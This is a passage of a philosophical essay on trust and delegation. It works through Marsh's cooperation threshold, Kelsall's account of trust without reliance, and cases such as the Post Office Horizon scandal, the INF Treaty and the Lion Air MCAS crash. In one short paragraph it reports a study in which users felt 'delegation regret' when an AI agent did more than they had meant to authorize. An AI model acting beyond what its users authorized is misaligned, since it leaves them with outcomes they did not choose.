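The limit is harder to apply when the alternatives are dangerous too. An exhausted pharmacist who stays to do the checks herself can also miss a fatal overdose. If the possible death of a patient rules out leaving the checks to the locum, it also rules out her doing them and nobody doing them. Every option then exceeds the limit, and she can hardly choose among them without asking how likely a death is under each.

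### Marsh's cooperation threshold

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Marsh devised a numerical model of trust for software agents that had to decide whether to work together. Trust in the model runs from −1, complete distrust, to +1, and an agent cooperates when its trust is above a "cooperation threshold". Marsh and his colleague Mark Dibben later called trust that is positive but below the threshold *untrust*. For example, Marsh's partner Patricia trusts him in general and would happily let him cook saag paneer, but would not let him operate on her brain.

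"Untrust" is a useful name for a pharmacist's attitude to a locum she thinks quite well of, but not well enough to leave in charge. The term describes how her trust compares with the threshold for delegating, which depends on much besides the locum. When she falls ill, the threshold drops and he goes from untrusted to trusted, though she has learned nothing new about him.

*And so, to Calculations*, another chapter by Marsh, gives a formula:

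cooperation threshold = (perceived risk / perceived competence) × importance

The more risky a situation is, the more trust the agent needs, and the more competent the other party seems, the less it needs. Importance means how much the agent wants the thing done, and it raises the threshold. The agent compares this figure with its trust in the particular situation, which the chapter defines as

utility × importance × general trust in the other party

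Importance, or how much the agent wants the thing done, therefore multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Suppose risk divided by competence is 0.5, and utility times general trust is 0.56. If importance is 0.9, the agent compares trust of 0.504 with a threshold of 0.45. If importance is 0.1, the figures are 0.056 and 0.05. The agent cooperates in both cases because its trust exceeds the threshold. Marsh offers the model as a simple one that others can adapt, and the obvious fix is to remove importance from the definition of trust.

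It would be better to remove utility from trust as well. If trust depended on what one stands to gain, the traveller whom a psychologist paid £500 to rely on a stranger would have trusted him more because of the money. In the delegation formula, a larger gain lowers the level of trust she needs to delegate, but doesn't change how much she trusts him.

In the same chapter, Marsh considers his brother, who can't fly a plane. Marsh would not ordinarily trust him to fly one, but asks whether he would if everyone else on board were incapacitated. He uses the example to show that trust depends on context. It seems simpler to say that his trust in his brother's flying is just as low as before. The plane will certainly crash if his brother doesn't fly it, so the outside option is as bad as failure and the threshold for delegating is 0.

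### Whether higher stakes lower trust or raise the threshold

We can apply the formula to the pharmacist's choice to leave the locum in charge on a quiet Monday night but not on Tuesday, when the patients are sicker. If L is 100 on Monday and 900 on Tuesday, with G and A as before, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.90, so trust of 0.69 is enough only on Monday. Falcone and colleagues also let the threshold depend on the value of the trustor's goal.

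But in *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi make the opposite simplification, that the threshold depends only on the trustor's character, such as whether she is prudent or reckless, and circumstances affect her degree of trust. On this version, if she stays on Tuesday, it must be because her trust has fallen.

Trust sometimes does fall as the stakes rise, and for good reasons. Sicker patients need more drugs, which gives the locum more chances to make a mistake. If he has a 0.69 chance of getting through a hundred prescriptions without one, and each carries the same small, independent risk, his chance of getting through a hundred and fifty is only about 0.57. Some people also work worse when they know that a slip could kill someone. Higher stakes for the trustor can also tempt the trustee more. James cites experiments by Snijders and Keren in which people were less likely to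 honour trust when they had more to gain by abusing it. One might reasonably trust a stranger to hand in a purse containing £10, but be much less confident if it contained £10,000.

All these reasons concern how the trustee is likely to perform. How serious a failure would be is not in itself evidence that he will fail. To find out whether the pharmacist's trust or her threshold has changed, we could go back to the ticket that pays £1 if the locum completes the checks. Suppose she would pay 69 pence for it on Monday. If she would pay the same on Tuesday but won't go home, her trust is the same and the threshold has risen. If she would now pay only 57 pence, her trust has fallen too.

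She should keep her estimate of the locum's reliability separate from the danger to the patients, because she may use the same estimate for several purposes. If she marks him down to 0.40 merely because Tuesday's patients are very ill, she will have the wrong figure when she works out how many spare staff to put on call. She may also treat him unfairly. He could accept being told that she is staying because the patients are in danger, but he could reasonably object if she told the agency that he had become less reliable.

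The simplification in *Transitivity in Trust* fits cases well where safer surroundings reduce how much trust the pharmacist needs in the locum *himself*. If the threshold for the whole task is 0.75 and there is a 0.90 chance that the records system and everything else outside his control will hold up, she needs trust of 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83, in his ability and willingness. She has only 0.77, which would be enough if the surroundings were certain to be safe, because she would then need only 0.75. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe this trade-off, saying that a trustor needs less trust in the trustee if the environment is reliable.

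### The Lockean thesis and the lottery

The *Lockean thesis*, named after John Locke, holds that believing something just means being confident of it above a certain threshold. Its best-known difficulty is the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one will win. A woman who knows this is 0.999999 confident that ticket number 1 will lose, so on the Lockean thesis she believes it will lose. She believes the same of every other ticket. If people should also believe what follows from their beliefs taken together, she should believe that every ticket will lose. But she knows that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises with a bigger lottery. Defenders of the thesis usually reply that it can be rational to believe each of many things without believing all of them together.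 This removes the contradiction, but it stops us from freely combining our beliefs when we reason, which is a large part of what beliefs are for.

A threshold for action doesn't lead to this paradox. Suppose an agency sends one locum to each of a hundred hospitals in a group, and everyone knows that exactly one locum will fail, but not which. Each hospital should trust its own locum to degree 0.99 and, with a threshold of 0.75, should leave the checks to him. If all hundred hospitals delegate, the group can expect to gain 99 × 100 − 300, or 9,600. Its director can approve all hundred decisions and still set money aside for the failure she knows is coming. Delegating to each locum doesn't commit her to believing that all hundred will succeed, which would contradict what she knows.

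The delegation threshold also explains why the woman doesn't throw her lottery ticket away. By keeping it, she loses at most a little space in her purse, worth perhaps a penny. If she throws it away and it wins, she loses a prize of, say, £1 million. Throwing it away would make sense only if she were more than 0.99999999 confident that it will lose, and she is only 0.999999 confident. This explanation holds whether or not she believes that the ticket will lose.

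The threshold also doesn't determine whether the pharmacist trusts someone outright. If she has to choose between a stranger at 0.99 and her colleague of ten years at 0.95, and the gain and loss would be the same with either, she should leave the checks to the stranger, even if she trusts only the colleague outright.

The director of the hospital group can treat the hundred decisions as separate only if the total loss is the sum of the losses at each hospital. Suppose she isn't sure how many locums will fail, and she has only one emergency pharmacist to cover for them. One failure would then do little harm, but two on the same night could be disastrous. How much trust each hospital needs before relying on a locum would depend on how many of the others were doing the same.

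## Trusting without delegating

A father thinks his seventeen-year-old daughter, who passed her driving test in the summer, is a careful driver, and he lets her take the car to school. In January she asks to borrow it for a party twenty miles away, which would mean driving home after midnight on icy roads, and he says no. A colleague of his turns down an excellent babysitter because he would rather put his children to bed himself.

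Both men trust someone and delegate nothing to her, but more trust would change only the father's decision. He would lend his daughter the car if he were certain that she would get home safely. His colleague is already certain that the babysitter would manage.

### Trust below the threshold

Suppose the father puts the chance that his daughter will get there and back without a crash at 0.98. For most purposes that is a lot of trust, and he would happily leave her in charge of the house or the dog if he had the same confidence in her there. But if a crash would be ninety-nine times as bad as the party would be good, the delegation threshold is 0.99, which is higher than his trust in her driving.

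Ice makes driving more dangerous for everyone, so the father's refusal may have little to do with his daughter. We can test this by asking whether he would lend the car that night to his brother, who has driven for twenty years. If not, he is refusing because of the road. If he would lend it to his brother, whose chance of a safe journey he puts at 0.995, then his daughter's inexperience is part of the reason he refuses her.

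Even then, he doesn't distrust her. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that distrust involves suspicion and a negative evaluation of somebody, not simply a pessimistic estimate of probability. The father thinks that his daughter would try hard to drive safely, but that this might not be enough. If he suspected that she would drink at the party and drive home anyway, he would distrust her, and he would probably refuse on a dry night as well. As D'Cruz remarks in his chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020), saying that someone can't be relied on to be gregarious doesn't insult her character.

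Katherine Hawley's definition of distrust, which Kelsall quotes, makes it harder to distinguish refusal from distrust. She defines distrusting someone to do something as believing that the person has a commitment to do it and yet not relying on them to meet it. Suppose two friends are going hiking and one has promised to bring the map. The other brings a map too, because she enjoys following the route herself. She believes her friend has a commitment but isn't relying on her to meet it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts her friend, which can't be right. The definition should count not relying on a commitment as distrust only if the reason is a bad opinion of the person who made it.

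### Why refusal can feel like distrust

The daughter may still feel distrusted, and being seventeen and missing a party don't fully explain why. According to Kelsall, trusting someone means believing them fit to be relied on, so if an occasion to rely on the daughter comes up and nobody does, she has some evidence that nobody trusts her.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely her father would have been to refuse anyway. Suppose she thought beforehand that there was a one-in-five chance that he considers her reckless. If he does, he would certainly refuse. If he doesn't, there is perhaps an even chance that he would refuse on a night like this. Once he has refused, she should raise the chance that he considers her reckless to one in three. But if the roads are so bad that he would refuse anybody, she should leave it at one in five.

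Her father can try to reassure her, but some common reassurances would be false or misleading. "It's not you, it's the other drivers" would be false if he would have lent the car to his brother. "Of course I trust you" is true of her driving to school but misleading about tonight. He could truthfully say that he thinks she is careful, that she has never driven on ice, and that he will lend her the car next weekend if the ice has melted. That promise is useful because she can check whether he keeps it. If the ice melts and he finds another excuse, she will have better reason to think that he doubts her character.

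The father also has a reason to help his daughter practise. If she never drives on ice, she will be no better at it next winter, and he will have the same grounds for refusing. Castelfranchi and Falcone warn that people who are too cautious about delegating miss good partners. A cautious parent may also keep a child from becoming one. The father could take her to an empty car park on an icy Sunday and sit beside her while she learns to handle a skid.

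People seem to draw similar lines with software. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, found that their trust varied with the task. They trusted the agent less with a task whose results were irreversible and visible to other people. They may have thought it more likely to get that task wrong, or they may have set a higher threshold for leaving the task to it unchecked. For example, a student may think an agent words every email equally well but still want to check the one to her professor, and she may report this as less trust.

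*Assistant or Actor?* also describes what it calls "delegation regret", in which users are unhappy because the agent did more than they had meant to authorize, even though it made no mistake. It recommends that designers separate advice from action and let users decide, task by task, how much the agent may do alone. A student who doesn't trust the agent enough to let it send the email could then still have it write the draft.

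### When more trust would make no difference

The colleague who turned down the babysitter wants to read to his children himself. If she read to them instead, he would miss what he wanted from the evening, however well she did it. People also write their own wedding speeches and visit their own mothers in hospital, which doesn't imply that they think nobody else could do it well.

People often don't delegate to someone they trust because another option is more convenient, as when Sarah chose Tom over Anna as a cat-sitter because he lived nearer. A lawyer may write a short letter herself because explaining the case to a trusted assistant would take longer. Both have an outside option that is better than delegating even if the trustee would succeed, so no degree of trust would change their minds.

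Someone who keeps a task because he is better at it than the trustee doesn't necessarily lack trust, but he may. If a man cooks better than his son does even at his best, he may keep Christmas dinner for himself however sure he is that his son would do his best. But if the son cooks just as well except that he burns the dinner one year in five, the father keeps it because he doesn't trust his son enough.

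Someone may also choose not to delegate to a person or tool they trust because they want to stay in practice. A pharmacist who leaves every dose calculation to software may find after some years that she can no longer do them quickly when the system crashes. One night of using the software makes little difference to her skill, so if she decides each night separately, she may find the software the better choice every time and still lose the skill. She could sensibly decide to do the calculations by hand every Wednesday, even if the software would do them at least as well each time.

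These cases create a difficulty for Castelfranchi and Falcone, who hold that trust partly consists in the trustor's belief that she is at least weakly dependent on the trustee. The colleague has no such belief about the babysitter, so on their account he doesn't trust her. But their formula for the *degree* of trust multiplies only opportunity, ability and willingness, and he could rate her very highly on all three. The formula seems the better guide, because whether he needs a babysitter affects whether he should hire her but not what he thinks of her.

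### When the trustor may not delegate

Sometimes the trustor would like to delegate but isn't allowed to. A student may be sure that her friend would write a better essay, but the university requires her to write her own. A voter may trust her sister's political judgement more than her own, but she can't hand over her vote for her sister to cast as she thinks best.

The law also limits what organizations may leave to machines. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on her or affects her to a similar degree. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if she has explicitly consented, or if a law authorizes it and protects her interests.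 In the first two cases, she can still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

Suppose a bank finds that its software predicts who will repay a loan more accurately than its loan officers do. If none of the exceptions applies, the bank still can't leave the decision entirely to the software, because the article's restriction applies however accurate the software is. The bank can let the software advise a loan officer who then decides. But if she approves every recommendation without looking at it, the bank has in practice delegated the decision to the software.

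Kelsall describes a case in which a rule about equal treatment has this effect. A regulator supervises three organizations, B, C and D, and must use the same procedures for all of them. It thinks B and C need little regulation but D is untrustworthy, so it regulates all three tightly. The philosophers Philip Pettit and Onora O'Neill have argued that regulation and coercion of this kind are incompatible with trust. Kelsall replies that they are incompatible only with *relying* on B and C in a trusting way. The regulator can still believe that B and C would behave well if it removed the rules, and can tell them so.

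Kelsall's answer seems right, though the regulator's trust may be hard to maintain. As long as the rules are strict, B and C may be behaving well only because they have to. Their good conduct is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave otherwise, so the regulator must use what it knew of them before. After ten years and several changes of management, it may have no good grounds for its opinion of either organization.

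### Trust without any reliance

These examples show that people can trust without delegating, but they don't show that people can trust without relying, because delegation is only one form of reliance. The father relies on his daughter not to take the car keys when he leaves them on a hook by the front door and goes to bed. Sarah may be relying on Anna to step in if Tom falls ill.

Thompson (2017), in *Trust without Reliance*, argues that it is misguided to analyse trust as reliance plus something else. He accepts that reliance frequently accompanies trust, but denies that trust requires it. Kelsall agrees, and develops the point by separating trust from what he calls *trusting reliance*. His definitions are roughly these:

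- X **trusts** Y to do something if X believes that, were X to rely on Y to keep a commitment to do it, Y would keep that commitment.
- X **trustingly relies** on Y to do something if X believes that Y has a commitment to do it and relies on Y to keep it.

The second definition is close to Hawley's definition of trust itself. By Kelsall's definitions, Sarah trusts both Tom and Anna but trustingly relies only on Tom. If she has no backup plan involving Anna, she isn't relying on Anna at all. It would be strange if she could begin to trust Anna just by learning that Tom was away that week, since she would have learned nothing about Anna.

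Kelsall uses a second version of the story to answer the possible objection that Sarah trusts Anna only in a general way, as one trusts a friend, and not with the cat in particular. In this version, Anna is Sarah's mortal enemy, but she loves cats so much that she would call a truce and look after Sarah's cat as well as Tom would. Sarah doesn't trust Anna in general, but she still trusts her with the cat, even though she asks Tom to look after it.

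The reply answers the objection, but it makes the commitment harder to identify. Anna the enemy would look after the cat because she loves cats, and Sarah could predict this without thinking about commitments, as Kant's neighbours could predict his walks. Kelsall could say that Anna would take on a commitment if she agreed to look after the cat, and that his definition concerns only whether she would keep it. Anna's love of cats would then be Sarah's reason for thinking that she would keep it.

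### Betrayal and reconciliation

Some philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance by the possibility of betrayal. They can object that if someone only believes something about another person and doesn't rely on her, she has no opportunity to betray him. Kelsall accepts this and concludes that the possibility of betrayal belongs to trusting reliance. Trust is connected with that possibility indirectly, because people who trust tend to put themselves in positions where others can betray them.

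He supports this by pointing out that people can feel betrayed by someone they didn't trust. Suppose a man stays with his unfaithful wife because he is afraid of being alone, although he doubts her promise to be faithful from now on. If she has another affair, she has betrayed him again, even though he half expected it.

The story of the cat can test the claim from the other direction. Suppose Sarah, who trusts Anna completely, hears that Anna went away for the weekend while looking after someone else's cat and left it without food. Sarah may be shocked, and she will think less of Anna, but it would be odd for her to say that Anna had betrayed *her*, though the cat's owner could say so. This suggests that Kelsall is right to connect betrayal with reliance.

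But reliance may not explain everything that matters in a betrayal. In Hieronymi's example, a friend repeats a secret he was told. The teller relied on him whether or not she was sure of him, but she loses more if she was sure. Kelsall can allow for this by saying that trust makes some betrayals worse, even though betrayal doesn't require it.

Another argument for connecting trust with reliance comes from therapeutic trust, the kind parents place in a teenager they suspect will throw a party. The philosopher Victoria McGeer calls this "substantial trust". She thinks that someone who relies on another despite serious doubts trusts more than someone who was confident all along.

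Kelsall replies with the example of Sam, whose partner Susan has cheated on him. They want to stay together, so Sam stops himself from checking up on her, although he doubts she will keep her promises. If she does keep them, his doubts will gradually fade. Most people would say that his trust is weakest just after the affair and then slowly recovers. On McGeer's view, it would be greatest at the beginning, when he relies on Susan despite his strongest doubts. Kelsall more naturally describes Sam as relying on Susan from the start and coming to trust her later.

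Kelsall also cites studies of people whose partners had been unfaithful. These people often said they had stayed for their family, for religious reasons or in the hope of eventually forgiving their partner, not because they trusted their partner. Many felt a strong urge to look at their partner's phone and took this urge as a sign of how little they trusted. Some still had doubts years later and said their trust was not as deep as before. These studies support Kelsall's account of how people use the word "trust", but a philosopher who thinks ordinary speech mixes up several things could still use the word differently.

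J. Adam Carter has objected that Susan might be grateful to Sam for trusting her without believing in her. Kelsall thinks she could be grateful, but for being relied on rather than for being trusted. She could also reasonably complain if Sam still doubted her after years of good behaviour, even if he had never looked at her phone. In that case, he would have relied on her all along without trusting her.

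Sam's case shows that reliance isn't enough for trust, but Kelsall needs examples like Anna and the regulator to show that trust can exist without reliance.

### A readiness to rely

Philosophers who want to preserve the link between trust and reliance could say that trust is a *readiness* to rely. This would explain why Sarah trusts Anna, since if Tom were away, Sarah would ask Anna instead. Kelsall himself says something similar when he answers the objection about betrayal.

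A woman of seventy might trust her closest friend, a midwife, to deliver a baby safely, even though she will never have another baby herself. This is not yet a problem for the proposal, because people can be ready to do things they never have occasion to do, just as a wine glass is fragile even if it never leaves its box.

Readiness to rely on someone is harder to define, because it can change while trust stays the same. The pharmacist was willing to leave the locum in charge on a quiet Monday but not on Tuesday, when the patients were sicker, although her opinion of him was the same. One could answer that trust is readiness to rely across the whole range of possible stakes. On that view, the more danger she would accept before deciding to stay, the more she trusted him.

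But people can be ready to rely for reasons that have nothing to do with trust. The traveller at the railway station was ready to leave her suitcase with a stranger for £500, though she thought he might well steal it. Other people trust without being ready to rely. Suppose a man hates being in anyone's debt. He is sure his friend would fetch him if he missed the last train, but he would sleep on a bench rather than ring her. He still seems to trust her. If we repaired the proposal by counting only the readiness that comes from his good opinion of her, and ignoring the effects of his pride, then his opinion of her would explain everything his readiness was supposed to explain.

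The proposal runs together two thoughts that the man might have about his friend:

- If I relied on her, she would come.
- If I needed help, I would rely on her.

He believes the first and knows the second is false. Kelsall's definition of trust uses only the first kind of thought, about what the trustee would do, so it gives the right answer about both the man and the woman whose friend is a midwife. But when Kelsall defends his examples, he often mentions thoughts of the second kind, such as that Sarah would rely on Anna if she lived closer. These thoughts are good evidence that Sarah trusts Anna, but her trust doesn't consist in them.

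Kelsall's full definition adds that one person trusts another *as* something, such as a friend, a wife or an employee. Without this condition, the definition might make trust too common. Someone who reads a newspaper article about a conscientious surgeon in Brazil may believe that she would keep any commitment she made to him, but he would probably say "I'd trust her" and not "I trust her". The condition can mark this difference because the reader has no relationship with the surgeon, whereas the woman and the midwife have been friends for years.

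Castelfranchi and Falcone would probably deny that the woman trusts the midwife to deliver a baby, because they hold that people trust others only in relation to a goal. But suppose the woman's granddaughter becomes pregnant and wants to give birth at home. The woman now has a goal, and she recommends her friend at once. She doesn't have to ask herself whether she trusts the midwife, because she decided that long ago.

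## Delegating without trust

A traveller is bleeding internally after a bus crash. The only doctor within a day's drive is a general practitioner who last performed abdominal surgery eleven years ago. He tells her this, and she can see his hands shaking. She thinks her chance of surviving is about 0.30 if he operates and about 0.05 if he doesn't. She asks him to operate.

A woman in a remote place agrees to let a man she barely trusts operate on her because her alternatives are so bad. In a city, she would refuse him and wait for a surgeon. Agreeing to the operation doesn't raise her opinion of him, but she delegates it as completely as a patient who admires her surgeon would, and she can't supervise any of it under anaesthetic.

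The traveller should agree to the operation even if she distrusts the doctor. Suppose he claims to have done the same operation last month, and the nurse's expression convinces her that he is lying. She lowers her estimate to 0.20, which is still four times her chance without him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can be forced to rely on someone they distrust, but still try to keep him at as safe a distance as possible. The traveller might ask the doctor only to stop the bleeding and leave the rest to a hospital, or ask the nurse to watch him, and we could learn more about her opinion of him from these requests than from her consent.

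People also delegate without trust because someone compels them to, because they want to find out what a trustee is like, or because they have safeguards against his failure.

### Compulsion and the Horizon accounts

The traveller had no alternatives because she was a long way from a hospital, whereas the British Post Office took away its subpostmasters' alternatives when it introduced a computer system called Horizon. Subpostmasters run local branches under contract, often alongside a shop of their own. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry, the Post Office began installing Horizon in about September 1999, and every branch was using it by early 2002.

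About 555 claimants later sued the Post Office over Horizon and related disputes. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), a ruling in that case, describes what a subpostmaster had to do every four or five weeks. She counted the branch's cash and stock and typed in the totals, and Horizon compared them with those it had calculated from the branch's transactions. If the till held £100 less than Horizon showed, she had to put in £100 of her own. From 2005, if the shortfall was more than £150, she could instead "settle centrally", which basically meant asking for time to pay. The branch could not trade in the next period until she completed a statement based on Horizon's figures.

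She also had no way to record on Horizon that she disputed a figure. A witness from Fujitsu, which supplied the system, said the designers had deliberately left out a "dispute" button. She could ring a helpline, but Horizon would not show the call.

Some subpostmasters presumably trusted Horizon throughout, but the inquiry found that complaints about false figures began almost as soon as the system arrived and grew louder over the years. The complaints were well founded, because Horizon had bugs that could make a branch's accounts show false losses, and it didn't alert subpostmasters to these bugs. Fraser concluded that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that its successor's robustness was questionable. He accepted that the 2017 version was far better, although the inquiry has since heard evidence that may weaken that conclusion.

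Although the Post Office chose the Horizon accounting system, subpostmasters still delegated to it. Each was answerable for her branch's accounts, and whenever she opened for another trading period, she left it to Horizon to calculate what the branch should hold. She could have given up the branch instead, though she might have lost her living. Compulsion of this kind leaves a person with a decision, but makes every option except one very hard to choose. If an official had typed in her totals and forged her signature, she would not have delegated anything, because she would have made no decision.

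People who have to use a system they distrust can try to check it. Subpostmasters could print lists of their transactions, at first only for the previous six weeks and later for sixty days. A single day's list from a busy branch was unmanageably long. The computer experts for both sides agreed that some causes of shortfalls would be difficult or impossible for subpostmasters to identify from the information they had. So a subpostmaster could be almost sure that a figure was wrong without being able to show why.

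### Trying an unknown trustee

A courier offers to help a baker who delivers bread to cafés every morning. She knows nothing about him, but she may give him one delivery to see how he does. We can call this a blind trial, in the sense that the baker has no information about the courier when she delegates to him.

Suppose a successful delivery by the courier is worth 10 to her, compared with driving the van herself, and a failed one is worth −20. Her delegation threshold is then 20/30, or about 0.67. She thinks half of all couriers are good and succeed nine times in ten, while the other half are poor and succeed three times in ten. She can't tell which kind he is, so her probability that he will succeed is 0.60. Giving him one delivery has an expected value of 6 − 8, or −2. If she needed only one delivery, she would do better to drive.

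But she has many more deliveries to come. If the first one succeeds, the chance that he is a good courier rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the probability that his next delivery will succeed also becomes 0.75. Each later delivery is then worth 7.5 − 5, or 2.5. If the first one fails, the chance that he is good falls to about 0.13, and she goes back to driving. With N further deliveries, the trial is worth

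−2 + 0.60 × 2.5 × N

This is positive if at least two further deliveries follow, and with ten it is 13. If she would also drop him when the first of those ten failed, it would be more than 20.

So the baker can sensibly delegate below her usual threshold because she expects to learn something about the courier. Parents might leave an unreliable teenager in charge of the house in the hope of making her more reliable, but the baker isn't trying to change the courier. She would be content to find out quickly that he is hopeless.

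A trial works best when failure costs little and the trustor can soon tell whether the work was good. It can mislead her if the courier knows she is testing him and takes special care. She also learns most about the kind of task she tried him on. If he delivers bread on time, she learns something about his punctuality but little about whether he would get a wedding cake up three flights of stairs without damaging it.

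### Safeguards in place of trust

In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, agreeing to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each government destroyed its own missiles, so each had to leave part of the work to a country it had spent forty years preparing to fight.

Neither side had to take the other's word. They exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. Each side's inspectors then checked the other's lists, watched the other destroy its missiles, and could visit listed sites at short notice. Each side could also station inspectors at the gates of a plant in the other's country. By mid-1991, they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

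Suppose an American official thought the Soviet Union had a 30% chance of complying if nobody checked and a 95% chance under inspection. She could reasonably support the treaty while thinking very poorly of the Soviet government. Inspection also reduced what the United States would lose if the Soviets cheated, because it could stop destroying its own missiles if it discovered the cheating early.

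Other safeguards reduce only the loss. Insuring the baker's deliveries would not make the courier more punctual, but if it cut her loss from 20 to 5, her threshold would fall to 5/15, or about 0.33, ignoring the premium. She could then give him the work without first finding out how reliable he was.

Delegation that rests on safeguards is only as secure as the safeguards. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. Much else had changed by then, so this doesn't prove that inspections had kept the treaty in force. But an official who had relied on inspectors would have had reason to reconsider in 2001, regardless of what Russia was doing.

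### Dependence without a decision

People sometimes depend on a system without having made any decision about it. When Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its pilots depended on a flight-control function that nobody had told them about, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added MCAS to its 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On this flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

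Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in 2019 that pilots' manuals and training had given no guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for crews to respond when it went wrong. The pilots could not have trusted or distrusted MCAS, since they didn't know it existed. They hadn't delegated anything to it either, because it operated only when the autopilot was off and they were flying the plane themselves.

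The pilots probably trusted the aircraft as a whole, and trusted Boeing to have designed it well, but they could do so without having an opinion of MCAS, which was one part of it. A passenger can likewise trust an airline without having any view of the company that supplies its fuel. Boeing's engineers, not the pilots, had delegated a task to MCAS. Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, after the crash. From then on, pilots could form an opinion of it and consider whether to fly an aircraft that had it.

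Subpostmasters were in a similar position with some of Fujitsu's staff. Fraser found that these employees could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that an inserted transaction could look like her own. Staff used one powerful support role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Until July 2015, the logs for such access recorded when someone logged on and off but not what they did. A subpostmaster who had come to distrust Horizon's figures might still have had no opinion of these people, because she didn't know they could alter her accounts.

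### Whether every delegation shows some trust

The traveller wouldn't have let the doctor operate if she had been certain that he would fail. This may suggest that she trusted him a little, and that anyone who decides to delegate must do the same. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold a similar view, that trust applies to any uncertain decision or plan and that even decisions with small risks require some trust.

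If any probability above zero counts as some trust, the objection is correct but trivial. The traveller would then also trust, to degree 0.05, her body to stop bleeding unaided. The objection is interesting only as the claim that people who delegate are fairly confident in the trustee, or at least think well of him.

The traveller's consent shows only how she compares her options, not that she is confident. She would have agreed whether she put the doctor's chance at 0.06 or 0.95, so someone who knows how bad her alternative is can infer only that her figure is above 0.05. Similarly, a subpostmaster who expected Horizon to report a false £200 loss every year might still have kept a branch that earned her £15,000. Her choice would show that she preferred keeping the branch to giving it up, but not that she believed the accounts.

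The traveller surely hopes that the doctor will save her, as the objector might reply, but people often hope for things they don't expect. Before the anaesthetic, she might dictate a letter for her children to read if she dies, whereas a patient who expected to live would be more likely to ask someone to change her flight. She can doubt that she will live and still rely on the doctor, because lying down on his table makes sense only on the supposition that he will try to save her and may succeed.

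The most plausible form of the objection is that she may trust the doctor to do his best without trusting him to succeed, since trust is always about something in particular. People in her position often do have this trust, but some people delegate without even that. A wounded prisoner of war may suspect that the enemy surgeon would be glad to see him die, and still consent to the operation because he will certainly die without it.

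People who delegate may nearly always trust someone, but not necessarily the person to whom they delegate. Under the INF Treaty, the American government trusted its own inspectors to count missiles correctly and report what they saw. That was not the same as trusting the Soviet government, which had to destroy the missiles. Similarly, a customer who hires a builder she doubts, only because she could sue him, is trusting the courts.

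Castelfranchi and Falcone argue instead that relying on safeguards is part of trust. On their account, a trustor's expectations of a trustee depend on her beliefs about his circumstances as well as his character, and those circumstances include any penalty he might face. If the customer thinks the builder will finish because he fears a lawsuit, she still expects *him* to finish. Two views described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would support this. Margaret Urban Walker includes fear of penalties among the motives a trustworthy person can have, and Russell Hardin thinks trustworthy people act from their own interest in keeping a relationship going.

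Castelfranchi and Falcone are right that many safeguards work by influencing the trustee. Inspection deters only a government that minds being caught, so an official who counts on deterrence needs some idea of how that government thinks. She should also use the higher figure, 0.95, when she decides whether to support the treaty. But if we call that figure her trust in the Soviet government, we need another name for the 0.30 she should expect if the inspections stop. The inspectors account for the difference. If the government's willingness to let them in is a sign of good faith, that is a reason to raise the 0.30 as well. Castelfranchi and Falcone's view also doesn't fit insurance, which pays the baker if the courier fails but gives her no reason to think that he won't.

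### Who answers for failure

People who hand a task to someone they think incompetent usually share the blame if it goes wrong. A father who lets a drunken friend drive his children home can't excuse himself by saying that the friend was driving. A traveller who hands a task to someone she thinks incompetent does have an excuse if she had nobody better to ask.

The traveller's lack of choice doesn't excuse the doctor if he is careless. If he operates carefully and she dies, he has probably done nothing wrong. But if he hurries to get to dinner and leaves a clamp inside her, he is as much to blame as if she had chosen him from a hundred surgeons. If being counted on is itself a reason to act, as some philosophers think, the doctor has that reason whether or not the traveller thinks well of him. He arguably has a stronger reason than usual to take care, since she can't protect herself by going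 elsewhere.

A person or organization that removes others' alternatives should take more responsibility for the results. The Post Office did nearly the opposite when it used Horizon's figures to hold subpostmasters liable for apparent losses. Between 2000 and 2013, it also relied on those figures to prosecute people in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that many hundreds of people across the United Kingdom had been wrongly convicted, and many thousands held responsible for losses that were not real.

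In court, the Post Office also treated subpostmasters as though they had freely vouched for Horizon's figures. It argued that a completed trading statement was a settled account, meaning one that both parties had agreed, with the legal consequences of agreement. Fraser rejected this, saying that nobody could criticize a subpostmaster for "accepting" an entry that she had no choice but to accept. This seems right outside the law too. We normally hold people to what they accept because they could have refused it, and that reason doesn't apply if refusing would have closed their business.

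The Post Office itself depended on Fujitsu to diagnose whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Fujitsu's staff sometimes debated whether to tell the Post Office what they had found, and the Post Office made misleading public statements about access to branch accounts because Fujitsu had kept the extent of its powers secret. This excuses some of what the Post Office said, but it could ask questions that its subpostmasters couldn't. For example, it could request audit data from Fujitsu showing which keys someone had pressed in a branch.

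The Post Office sometimes chose not to ask about problems with Horizon. On 1 July 2016, its chief executive called for a report on online criticisms of the system, and a colleague ordered an urgent review. Later that day, the colleague told the same people to stand down. Fraser could think of no justifiable reason for this. The inquiry has since concluded that some of the Post Office's senior staff knew, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could produce false figures. It blames both companies, although the law doesn't allow it to decide whether anyone is criminally or civilly liable.

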